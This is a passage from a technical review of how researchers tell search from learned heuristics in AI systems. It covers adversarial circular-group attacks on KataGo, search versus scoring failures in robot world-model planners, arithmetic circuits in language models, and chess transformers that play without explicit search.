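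Wu offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning that at each layer every point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but on a loop the total comes back round and the network counts the same liberties again, so a group about to die would look very safe. In a ring of twelve stones with five liberties, a total passed in one direction could go round three times in 36 layers and reach fifteen.

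A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu thinks that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so the simple method would almost always work in training. He was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation but said he had no direct confirmation. The paired positions fit his explanation well. However, hand-written code already supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts, so if Wu is right, the network must also rely on a count of its own.

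If this explanation is correct, the blunder shows a good deal about what KataGo learned but almost nothing about whether it compares moves before playing, because a program that only looked up the network's top-ranked move would make the same miscount.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against the newest large network without search, and none of 400 games when that network searched with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing circular groups.

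*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's training on circular groups, which by then had run longer and used more positions. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, nine times. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, trained against that final version, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another new adversary won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the original KataGo. Both versions of KataGo used the same kind of search, so how quickly errors disappear with more search also depends on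 what the program has learned and which of its gaps the opponent exploits. This limits what an investigator can conclude from varying the search budget without knowing something about the network.

The third defence tested part of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. They trained it only on its own games until, with enough search, it played at the level of top professionals. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with circular groups. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

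Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, and they suspect that self-play training does. Their finding counts against the neighbour-to-neighbour part of Wu's account as a general explanation, but not against the part about rare positions, because the transformer also learned from games in which large loops hardly ever arise. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but this result gives little reason to expect them to fix the problem.

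### Heuristics inside a searcher

A reasonable objection is that these errors were in fact evidence of heuristics. The network's policy and value are learned heuristics, and they were wrong about an unfamiliar pattern. On this view, the search worked correctly but carried their error into its result.

That describes what happened well, but an observer who said "this program applies heuristics" and meant that it does not search would still have been wrong. KataGo is a hybrid, so "search or heuristics" is too coarse a question. It is more useful to ask what each part does and where the mistake enters. In KataGo, the policy proposes moves, the rules predict their results exactly, the value scores those results, and the tree search compares the moves. The mistake enters with the scores, and the policy and the scores together keep the search from finding it. Carlini's chess engine also searched,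 but its mistake entered with the predictions, because it allowed the opponent illegal replies.

A network inside a searching program may look like a pure heuristic from outside but do some planning of its own, as the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero appears to. Comparing options can also cause errors. A planner that takes the highest of many imperfect scores tends to pick one that is too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse.

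Finding which part of KataGo causes the error means changing one part and holding the others fixed. Varying the number of search visits with the same network showed how much of the error search could correct. Breaking the circular group's loop with the search off showed that the network misjudged the position on its own. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer showed that the weakness did not depend on convolution. The game records alone could not have shown which part was responsible, but they did show researchers which positions to examine.

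## Robot planners that imagine the wrong outcome

KataGo has the rules of Go built in, so its blunders about circular groups came from how it scored positions, not from wrong predictions. A robot arm's planner has no built-in rules for what happens when the arm pushes a block. It has to learn a world model from recordings, and wrong predictions can lead it to choose bad actions even if it scores outcomes well. These planners are designed to search, so researchers can study what mistakes a searching system makes when its predictions are good and when they are poor.

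### From a goal image to a movement

PushT is a common test for planners that work from camera images. On a flat simulated surface, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The planner receives an image of the current scene and an image of the goal, and then works as follows:

1. An image encoder turns both images into long lists of numbers that summarize what they show.
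2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of actions, each lasting 30 steps of the simulator.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the encoded image that the actions would lead to.
4. The planner gives each sequence a *cost*, which is mainly the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the goal. A lower cost is better.
5. It keeps the ten cheapest sequences and draws 300 new ones from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to those ten.

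The planner repeats steps 3 to 5 for 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 evaluations per plan, and then carries out the average of the last ten sequences it kept. Engineers call this the *cross-entropy method*. It is search in the full sense, with the predictor as the world model and the cost as the evaluation.

### Missed plans and misjudged plans

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures of planners that use two published world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which have the same image encoder but different predictors. A planner can fail because it never tried a good sequence of actions, or because its scoring function ranked a bad sequence first. In both cases, an observer sees only that a block ended up in the wrong place.

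To tell these cases apart, Jia and colleagues needed tasks with a known solution. They cut 30-step windows out of recorded demonstrations and used the last frame of each as the goal, so the recorded actions were certain to solve the task. After each failure, they scored the known solution with the planner's scoring function. If it scored better than every sequence the planner had evaluated, they called the failure a *search failure*, since the planner would have ranked the solution first if it had evaluated it. Otherwise they called it a *scoring failure*, because at least one sequence the planner had tried scored at least as well as the known solution.

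On the 96 official PushT episodes, the planner failed 34 times with DINO-WM, and 29 of those were search failures. With JEPA-WM it failed 28 times, and 23 were search failures. In one PushT task, the known solution had a cost of 0.091, while the best recorded candidate had a cost of 0.33.

The researchers checked these labels on 64 other PushT tasks. For each task, they carried out 900 of the sequences that the planner had considered. The planner failed 20 of the tasks when it used DINO-WM, and at least one of the 900 sequences worked in only three of those 20. These were the same three tasks that the researchers had labelled scoring failures by comparing costs.

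The results were very different on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, closes drawers and presses buttons. Using the same method with half as many rounds, the planner failed 67 of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, and all were scoring failures.

### A sound cost applied to wrong predictions

A scoring failure can come from a poor evaluation or a poor world model. To find out which was responsible on Metaworld, Jia and colleagues carried out several DINO-WM plans per task and recomputed the cost from the image of the scene the arm actually reached.

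They compared the two versions of the cost using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose two successful plans cost 0.2 and 0.5, and two failed plans cost 0.3 and 0.9. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect cost scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

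The evaluation's AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. The evaluation could therefore distinguish success from failure, but the world model predicted the wrong outcomes.

These figures pool plans from different tasks, which hides part of the problem. Within a single task, the cost function ordered 98% of pairs of plans correctly when applied to real outcomes, but only 25% when applied to predicted ones. Random prediction errors would give about 50%. The figure is lower because the comparison includes the planner's own choices, which it selected for their low predicted cost.

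In one task, the arm had to open a door. The world model predicted that the chosen plan would swing the door open, with a score of 0.79 (lower is better). In the simulator, the door opened much less far, and the actual score was 1.67. The known solution does open the door, but the world model gave it a worse predicted score of 1.00. The planner had compared thousands of plans and chosen one that it predicted would work, but someone who saw the arm stop with the door half open might think it had applied a learned routine to the wrong door.

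### Why the cheapest plan tends to be an underestimated one

The optimizer's curse explains how a planner can end up with such a plan. Write the predicted cost of a plan as its real cost plus a prediction error:

predicted cost = real cost + ε.

Suppose the planner compares *N* plans with the same real cost, and its prediction errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The errors are unbiased, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which here is the one with the most negative error.

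The probability that a given error is below −*t* is roughly e^(−*t*²/2σ²), so we expect about *N* · e^(−*t*²/2σ²) of the *N* plans to have an error that low. This number falls to one when

*t* = σ√(2 ln *N*),

which is therefore roughly how far the planner underestimates the cost of the plan it chooses. For *N* = 9,000, ln *N* is about 9.1 and the gap is about 4.3σ. The formula is accurate only for extremely large *N*, and the exact average for 9,000 plans is closer to 3.8σ. If σ is 0.1, a plan with a real cost of 0.6 would appear to cost about 0.2.

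Prediction errors can make a planner prefer a bad plan to the solution only if they are large enough compared with the real differences between plans. Suppose the known solution has a real cost of 0 and every plan the planner tried has a real cost of at least Δ. One of those plans can have a predicted cost as low as the solution's only if the two prediction errors differ by at least Δ. If errors are much smaller than Δ, the planner would recognize the solution if it tried it, so a failure means it never did. If errors are large, the planner will often find a bad plan that looks better than the solution. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their order.

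On Metaworld, the prediction errors were large enough that the planner typically rated worse plans above the known solutions. The known solutions had a real cost of 0 but a median predicted cost of 0.58. The plans the planner found with the lowest predicted cost had a median predicted cost of 0.32 and a median real cost of 0.63.

The real planner does not meet the formula's assumptions. It draws each round of sequences close to those it rated well in the round before, and its errors are neither independent nor zero on average. Jia and colleagues therefore used the formula to make predictions about the planner and tested those predictions separately.

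### What a larger search changes

Jia and colleagues raised the number of sequences per round from 300 to 1,200 to test what causes the failures. The larger search should help on PushT if failures there come from missed plans. If Metaworld failures come from prediction errors, it should mostly find plans that only look better.

With a larger search, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 on PushT and went from 45 to 43 of 112 on Metaworld. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the real cost fell in only 48.

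The results for JEPA-WM are less clear. Its successes rose from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld. The researchers had expected a net gain of no more than three on Metaworld, but the rise there could be chance (p = 0.21). They also measured whether tasks with a larger drop in predicted cost had a larger drop in real cost. For DINO-WM, the rank correlation was clearly different between PushT (0.51) and Metaworld (−0.10). For JEPA-WM, it was 0.24 on PushT and −0.02 on Metaworld, a difference that could also be chance.

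On 28 development tasks from Metaworld, the researchers reduced the search to 30 sequences per round, or 450 evaluations in total. The planner solved fewer tasks, but every failure was still a scoring failure. In each one, 450 evaluations were enough to find a plan that scored at least as well as the solution.

### Changing only the predictor

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides the quality of the predictions, so comparing them cannot show that prediction errors cause the difference. Jia and colleagues therefore stayed with PushT and kept the planner, the image encoder and the cost function the same. They changed only the predictor, storing its weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, for example, each weight in a row of the network can take at most 16 different values.

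They ran the planner on 96 new episodes at each level of precision:

| Precision | DINO-WM: solved | DINO-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: solved | JEPA-WM: scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55 | 12 of 41 (29%) | 57 | 4 of 39 (10%) |
| 6 bits | 34 | 37 of 62 (60%) | 59 | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| 5 bits | 24 | 53 of 72 (74%) | 52 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| 4 bits | 8 | 82 of 88 (93%) | 33 | 41 of 63 (65%) |

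At 3 bits, on a separate set of 32 tasks, neither model solved any task and every failure was a scoring failure.

The planner ran the same search with the same number of evaluations in every row of this table. Only its world model got worse, and that changed most of its failures from one type to the other. This corresponds to moving along the planner's row in the two-by-two table for the ring of twelve rooms.

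The experiment also counts against the common rule that searching systems decline gradually and rule-based ones fail abruptly. As precision fell, DINO-WM lost successes at every step. JEPA-WM lost almost nothing down to 5 bits, solved a third of the episodes at 4 bits and solved none at 3 bits. Both used the same search method, so the shape of the decline depended on how well each predictor withstood the loss of precision.

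Moving the goal further away can have a similar effect. With DINO-WM, 3 of 20 failures on the 64 development tasks were scoring failures. When the researchers doubled the time between the start and the goal on 32 of those tasks, 13 of 25 failures were scoring failures. With JEPA-WM, however, 18 of 19 failures on the distant goals were still search failures.

### Copying old movements instead of comparing new ones

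Jia and colleagues also tested a method that uses no world model. It finds the 30 recorded movements whose start and end positions best match the robot's current and goal positions, and carries out their average. This is a heuristic because it does not compare predicted outcomes.

The heuristic solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When the planner used its cost function to pick the best of the same 30 movements, it solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. On PushT, the heuristic solved 44 of 96 episodes, while a planner that started its search from recorded movements solved 80 with DINO-WM and 79 with JEPA-WM. Judged by errors alone, the heuristic would appear to have more foresight than the planner on Metaworld and less on PushT.

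The heuristic depends heavily on being told where the robot's hand should end up. Without that information, it solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Its lead over a planner that searched from recorded movements came mostly from placing the hand correctly, and its lead in placing the object could be due to chance.

### Failing with perfect predictions

If poor predictions cause scoring failures, almost all the failures of a planner with perfect predictions should be search failures. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of this experiment in *IMWM*. They replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which gave the planner the exact outcome of each sequence, and kept the cost function and search budget the same.

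On Two-Room, where an agent has to go through a doorway, the planner succeeded in 85.5% of episodes with perfect predictions and 87.7% with learned ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On OGBench-Cube, where a robot has to push a block, perfect predictions raised success from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 86 of the 87 failures with perfect predictions on Two-Room, and 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube, none of the sequences that the researchers logged reached the goal.

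A planner with a correct map of the twelve rooms never errs because it has only two directions to compare. The robot tasks have far too many sequences to try, so even a planner with a perfect world model can miss the ones that work. Gao and colleagues limit their claim to these two tasks and the original search budget, and a larger search might have found more solutions.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested DINO-WM and JEPA-WM by carrying out every sequence in the planner's last round. Their results on PushT agree with those of Jia and colleagues. When JEPA-WM made one plan per episode from 320 evaluations, it succeeded in 12.5% of episodes, and the last round contained a successful sequence in only 26.4% of episodes. With 9,000 evaluations, these figures rose to 67.4% and 68.8%.

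On PointMaze, where the planner has to move a ball through a maze, the small search found a successful sequence of actions in 90.3% of episodes, but the sequence the planner ranked best succeeded in only 56.2%. This weakness almost disappeared from the results when the planner could observe the outcome of its first few actions and plan again. It then succeeded in 89.6% of episodes with the small search and 91.0% with the large one. A planner that gets frequent feedback can correct a bad choice before it becomes a visible mistake, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it chooses.

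Zhang and Li also identify a type of failure that the division into search and scoring leaves out. The planner averages its best sequences and carries out the result without scoring it. This average can fail where the best-scoring sequence would have worked. For instance, if two good plans go round an obstacle on opposite sides, their average may go straight into it.

One of their results seems to conflict with the explanation for Metaworld. They ranked the last round's sequences by cost and scored how far the top-ranked sequence fell short of the best one, where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. On PointMaze, using real outcomes instead of predicted ones lowered JEPA-WM's score from 0.61 to 0.06, so the shortfall came mostly from the predictions. On a Metaworld reaching task, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83, which suggests the cost itself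 was poor.

The likely reason is that the goal was out of reach, since none of the planner's sequences on that task succeeded within the 30 steps it planned ahead. Jia and colleagues found the same problem with Metaworld's official goals, which are 100 steps away, and built their shorter tasks to avoid it. But on PushT, where the goals were within reach, using real outcomes also improved the figure only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53. Determining whether the prediction or the evaluation caused a scoring failure therefore requires a comparison with real outcomes.

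### What the method requires

To label a failure, an investigator needs a known solution to the task and access to the scores the planner gives its plans. Carrying out the rejected plans also requires an environment that can return to exactly the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a real robot. All three papers used simulated tasks. Jia and colleagues tested two world models trained on recordings of real robots, but they did so in a simulated kitchen, and they found only scoring failures. Their evidence for search failures comes from PushT and one other simple two-dimensional task, in which an agent has to find a door in a wall.

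The labels also depend on which solution and which candidates the investigator compares. A larger search would not necessarily fix a search failure, and a planner with a scoring failure may have missed other solutions that its cost function would have ranked first.

Jia and colleagues tested how informative a label is about a single failure by trying two remedies on the PushT episodes. Starting the search from recorded movements should repair search failures, and averaging recorded movements without the model should repair scoring failures. In 188 failures, only one of the two remedies worked, and the label matched that remedy in 151 of them, compared with about 136 expected by chance. The labels were clearly better than chance for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

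## Learned rules that generalise: arithmetic in language models and chess without built-in search

Engineers built the robot planners to search, so the researchers who studied their mistakes already knew the mechanism. By contrast, a language model learns how to do arithmetic during training, and researchers have had to look inside the networks to find the method. One team found thousands of simple rules, none of which could do a sum alone. Together the rules generalise well. Llama3-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, gets 97% of additions right when both numbers are 300 or less. This is a problem for the usual diagnostic, which rests on the assumption that a system that relies on rules will fail abruptly where their coverage ends.

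### Finding the rules behind a subtraction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first looked for the *circuit*, a small set of components that does most of the computation for this task. The main components of a transformer are *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which process the information at each position.

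The researchers found the circuit by activation patching. They ran a model on one sum, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards the answer to the second sum. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers fixed every other component's activity at its average, the circuit still recovered 96% of the full model's score for the correct answer.

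Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, but about 200 per layer were enough for any one operator, or 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons against the two numbers in the sum, and many of the plots showed a recognizable rule:

- **Range:** one neuron is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
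- **Remainder:** another responds when the answer is divisible by 8.
- **Digit pattern:** another responds when the answer's tens digit is 5.
- **Identical numbers:** another responds when the two numbers are equal, and in a subtraction it raises the score of 0.

To classify the neurons, the researchers listed the sums that each rule covers and the sums that activate each neuron most strongly. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule.

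A match shows only a correlation, so the researchers also ran two ablation tests. In the first, they switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on sums covered by the rule, and fell less on other sums. In the second, for each sum, they switched off neurons from several of the rules that covered it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, a smaller model with published training snapshots, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every snapshot tested.

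### How partial rules pick out one answer

Such rules can together produce an answer that none of them stores. Suppose a model calculates 226 − 68 using the five rules below, which are simplified versions of the types that Nikankin and colleagues found. Each rule gives one vote to every number it allows.

| Rule triggered by 226 − 68 | Numbers from 0 to 999 that get a vote |
|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 31 |
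| The answer is between 130 and 160 | 31 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 100 |
| The answer's tens digit is 5 | 100 |
| The answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 333 |

Only 158 gets all five votes. If the model loses the rule about the last digit, 152, 155 and 158 tie with four votes each. If it loses any other single rule, 158 still wins, because the remaining rules overlap enough to exclude everything else. The next table gives the chance of a correct answer when the model loses some of its rules at random and breaks ties at random:

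| Rules lost | Chance of answering 158 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 2% |

An unfamiliar problem that triggers fewer rules has the same effect as removing rules, so the performance of a library of heuristics can decline gradually. With hundreds of rules of different strengths, the decline could be much smoother than with five.

The same overlap explains how the rules can handle sums that were not in the training data. One neuron can detect the answer's range from the rough sizes of the two numbers, and another can detect its last digit from their last digits, so each rule applies to thousands of sums. The circuit has 3,200 neurons, while a full table of subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative answers would need 45,451 entries.

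Nikankin and colleagues also examined why Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong, by comparing 50 sums it got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. Although the sample is small, this suggests that the model fails because its rules raise the correct answer's score too little, not because it has no rule for the case.

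### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a very different account. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles. The activity for a number *a* is roughly

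*C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …],

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the model's activity. A circle combined with a line makes a helix.

On this account, a model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. One example is 36 + 48. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 48 at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or one full turn and 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, so the answer ends in 4. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 302.4 degrees, the position of 84. The line can distinguish 84 from 184, which share a position on both circles.

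Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching a reconstruction of the helix into GPT-J in place of the real activity. Restoring the real activity for the first number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. The helix alone raised it by up to 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing just the helix from the activity made the model perform about as badly as removing all the activity for that number.

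They could not work out how the model combines two helices into one. They traced this step to the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 and suspect it uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they did not find that computation in the network. The evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified method.

The two accounts are largely compatible at the level of single neurons. A neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 5 could be reading the circle with period 5, and a range neuron could be reading the line or the circle with period 100. The ablation tests do not distinguish between the accounts either, because under both, a neuron tuned to a feature should matter most for sums with that feature.

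The two accounts do conflict over what the neurons compute together. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models follow a single algorithm, and they treat circular features as one part of a broader mixture of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the neurons carry out a definite algorithm, though perhaps alongside others. The dispute depends largely on the step that nobody has isolated. Several explanations also fit a single network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The arithmetic dispute matters less for the distinction between search and heuristics, though, because the model doesn't predict and compare the outcomes of different actions on either account.

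### Wrong by ten

GPT-J's errors follow a strong pattern. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, it got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

When GPT-J's answer to an addition problem is 10 too low, the cause does not seem to be a forgotten carry. A teacher who saw a pupil write 36 + 48 = 74 would suspect that mistake and conclude that the pupil adds column by column. If GPT-J forgot to carry, answers that were 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. They attribute the errors to the final step, where neurons with a period of 10 also raise the scores of numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer. The model's slight preference for smaller numbers would explain why its wrong answers are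 more often too low than too high.

The library of five rules makes the same kind of mistake. If only the rules for the last digit and the range from 150 to 180 remain, 158 ties with 168 and 178. Errors of ten therefore fit column addition, rotation and a library of rules. The pattern of which sums went wrong counted against column addition but did not distinguish rotation from a library of rules.

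### Chess with one look at the board

Unlike chess, arithmetic does not seem to need planning, so it may be unsurprising that a model can do it without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, investigated how well a network could play chess if it learned from a searching program but did not search itself. They took positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, estimated the chance of winning for every legal move in each position. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

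The program has the network score each legal move, usually about 30, and plays the highest-scoring one. This resembles a search one move deep, but the program never computes the resulting position or the opponent's replies.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it could not have achieved this score by remembering positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from matching a network's inputs and outputs more closely to the structure of the game.

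Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated only 2299 against other programs, while the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2713. They suggest that the network's rating was lower against programs than against people because people resign lost games that programs play out, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggest that ratings from the two groups of players are hard to compare.

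In a completely won position, the network sometimes drifts between different ways of winning until the game ends in a draw. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters had a checkmate in three moves but began one in five. The researchers had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so the scores did not favour the faster one. A searching program that used the same scores could drift in the same way, so this weakness does not show an inability to plan. For games on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them were clearly winning.

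### What "no explicit search" leaves open

Ruoss and colleagues say their network plays without *explicit* search, meaning no program around the network builds a tree of future moves. This does not show that the network applies only heuristics. It processes each position through 16 successive layers, and later layers could use what earlier ones computed about the opponent's reply. Simple operations in a fixed order can carry out a search, as Carlini's chess engine does with a long list of text replacements.

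Ruoss and colleagues mention that transformers might spread a step-by-step computation across their layers. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A small network solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers might help a network look ahead, but they might also help it recognize more complicated patterns. Researchers have since found look-ahead inside the network of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero.

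The network runs the same number of layers for every move it scores, whether the position is easy or hard, so its response time would not show whether it searches or applies heuristics.

### Boards that never occurred in training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on nearly the same positions. Their network imitates Stockfish's best move directly instead of scoring moves one by one, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

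In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, so a player can have three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers removed all such positions from the training data, about 2.5 million out of 528 million, and tested the network on positions of this kind. They also tested it on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and on artificial boards with two to four rooks and up to 15 knights.

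All the network's moves were legal on familiar positions, and at least 96% were legal on most of the new sets. On the boards crowded with knights, 90.2% were legal, but the network's move matched Stockfish's only 2% of the time, compared with 56.3% on ordinary test positions.

The network made an illegal move in only four of 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces. In all four it moved a *pinned* piece, one that cannot move without exposing the king. An observer might conclude that the network has rules for how pieces move but sometimes misses this exception. Carlini's engine, which searches, makes a related mistake about illegal replies.

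The network also seems to have kept its opening habits from standard chess. In 695 of the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions (72%), it moved the queen's pawn or the pawn beside it two squares forward, both of which are popular first moves in standard chess. Stockfish made one of those two moves in 28% of the positions. But the network's preference could equally come from an internal search that used scores learned from standard chess.

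The researchers measured the network's playing strength in tournaments against five weakened levels of Stockfish. The network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Both kinds of game began after a series of opening moves that the network had not chosen, so weak first moves cannot explain its lower score in Chess960.

The network did worse still in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It came last, winning 76 of its 500 games (15%). The paper's version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a more cautious title, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, and calls the network's strategic reasoning "more limited" than its command of the rules.

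### Graceful by one measure, brittle by another

Other researchers describe Ruoss and colleagues' network as brittle. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues write that the performance of such networks "collapses on Chess960". Their own experiment measured how well probes could read strategic concepts from the network's activity, not how well the network played. They trained probes for six concepts, such as whether a knight has a secure advanced square (an *outpost*), and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

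The probes became less accurate on Chess960, which Lomasov and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns. They put the drop at 10–20%, but in their results the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points across three kinds of probe and six concepts, and average just under 8. A probe trained on standard positions may also fail to transfer to new ones even if the network still represents the concept. Even for standard chess, which the network plays very well, the probes' accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, so it is a poor guide to how well the network plays.

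Ruoss and colleagues did find a large drop in playing strength on Chess960, but in their 9-million-parameter network. The main results look quite different side by side:

| Measure | Source | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Mészáros and colleagues | 100% | 96.5% (Chess960 starts) |
| Complete puzzle solutions | Mészáros and colleagues | 58.8% | 54.7% (unfamiliar sets of pieces) |
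| Agreement with Stockfish's first choice | Mészáros and colleagues | 56.3% | 22.7% (Chess960 starts) |
| Tournament score against Stockfish | Mészáros and colleagues | 61% | 36% (Chess960) |
| Lichess rating | Mészáros and colleagues | 1550 | 1571 (Chess960) |
| Lichess rating, 9-million-parameter network | Ruoss and colleagues | 2054 | 1539 (Chess960) |
| Probe accuracy, knight outposts | Lomasov and colleagues | 83.6% | 72.4% (Chess960) |

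Whether these networks look graceful or brittle depends on whether one reads only the first two rows or only the next two. Some of the figures are also misleading on their own. The drop in agreement with Stockfish's first choice probably exaggerates the decline, because a starting position offers many good moves and the network and Stockfish can reasonably choose different ones. Counting any of Stockfish's ten best moves as correct raises the network's result on Chess960 starts to 88.8%, but this is too generous, because Mészáros and colleagues estimate that only about 12 moves are realistic choices, so picking one of them at random would score about 83%.

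The Lichess ratings suggest that Mészáros and colleagues' network lost no strength in Chess960, but it faced different opponents there. Their average rating was 2041, compared with 1572 in standard chess, and 57% of the games were against humans, compared with 14%. The researchers suggest that people also depend on memorized openings and play worse without them, which would hide a decline in the network. Stockfish searches in the same way in both games, so the tournament is the better comparison.

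Evidence of brittleness in language models is sometimes cited in the same debate, but those models are trained very differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) had six general language models evaluate 500 pairs of chess positions, each consisting of a position without pawns and the same position rotated 180 degrees. Without pawns, the rotation doesn't change who is winning. Each model scored the two positions within three pawns' worth of each other in at most 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal.

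*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) examines whether high benchmark scores show that language models fine-tuned on chess understand the game. Tang trained variants of one model, KinGPT, on 13.3 million puzzle positions, on about 55,000 positions from games that Stockfish played against itself, and on both sets combined. The variants share the same basic model but differ in their training positions, so comparing them is a good way to find out how much a system's errors depend on what it has learned.

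### What smooth generalisation rules out

The chess networks' success on new positions is strong evidence that they don't rely on a table that stores a move for each position. No table of training positions would contain a board with 15 knights. The networks' success doesn't show whether a network uses overlapping rules, an algorithm or an internal search.

Legal moves are especially weak evidence about whether a system searches. A planner with a correct model of the rules would play legally, but a library of simple rules could also produce legal moves on almost any board. Whether a bishop can move along a diagonal depends mainly on the squares of that diagonal, so a rule learned from ordinary games still works when the rest of the board looks strange. Nikankin and colleagues cite work on a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and appears to do so with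 many separate heuristics.

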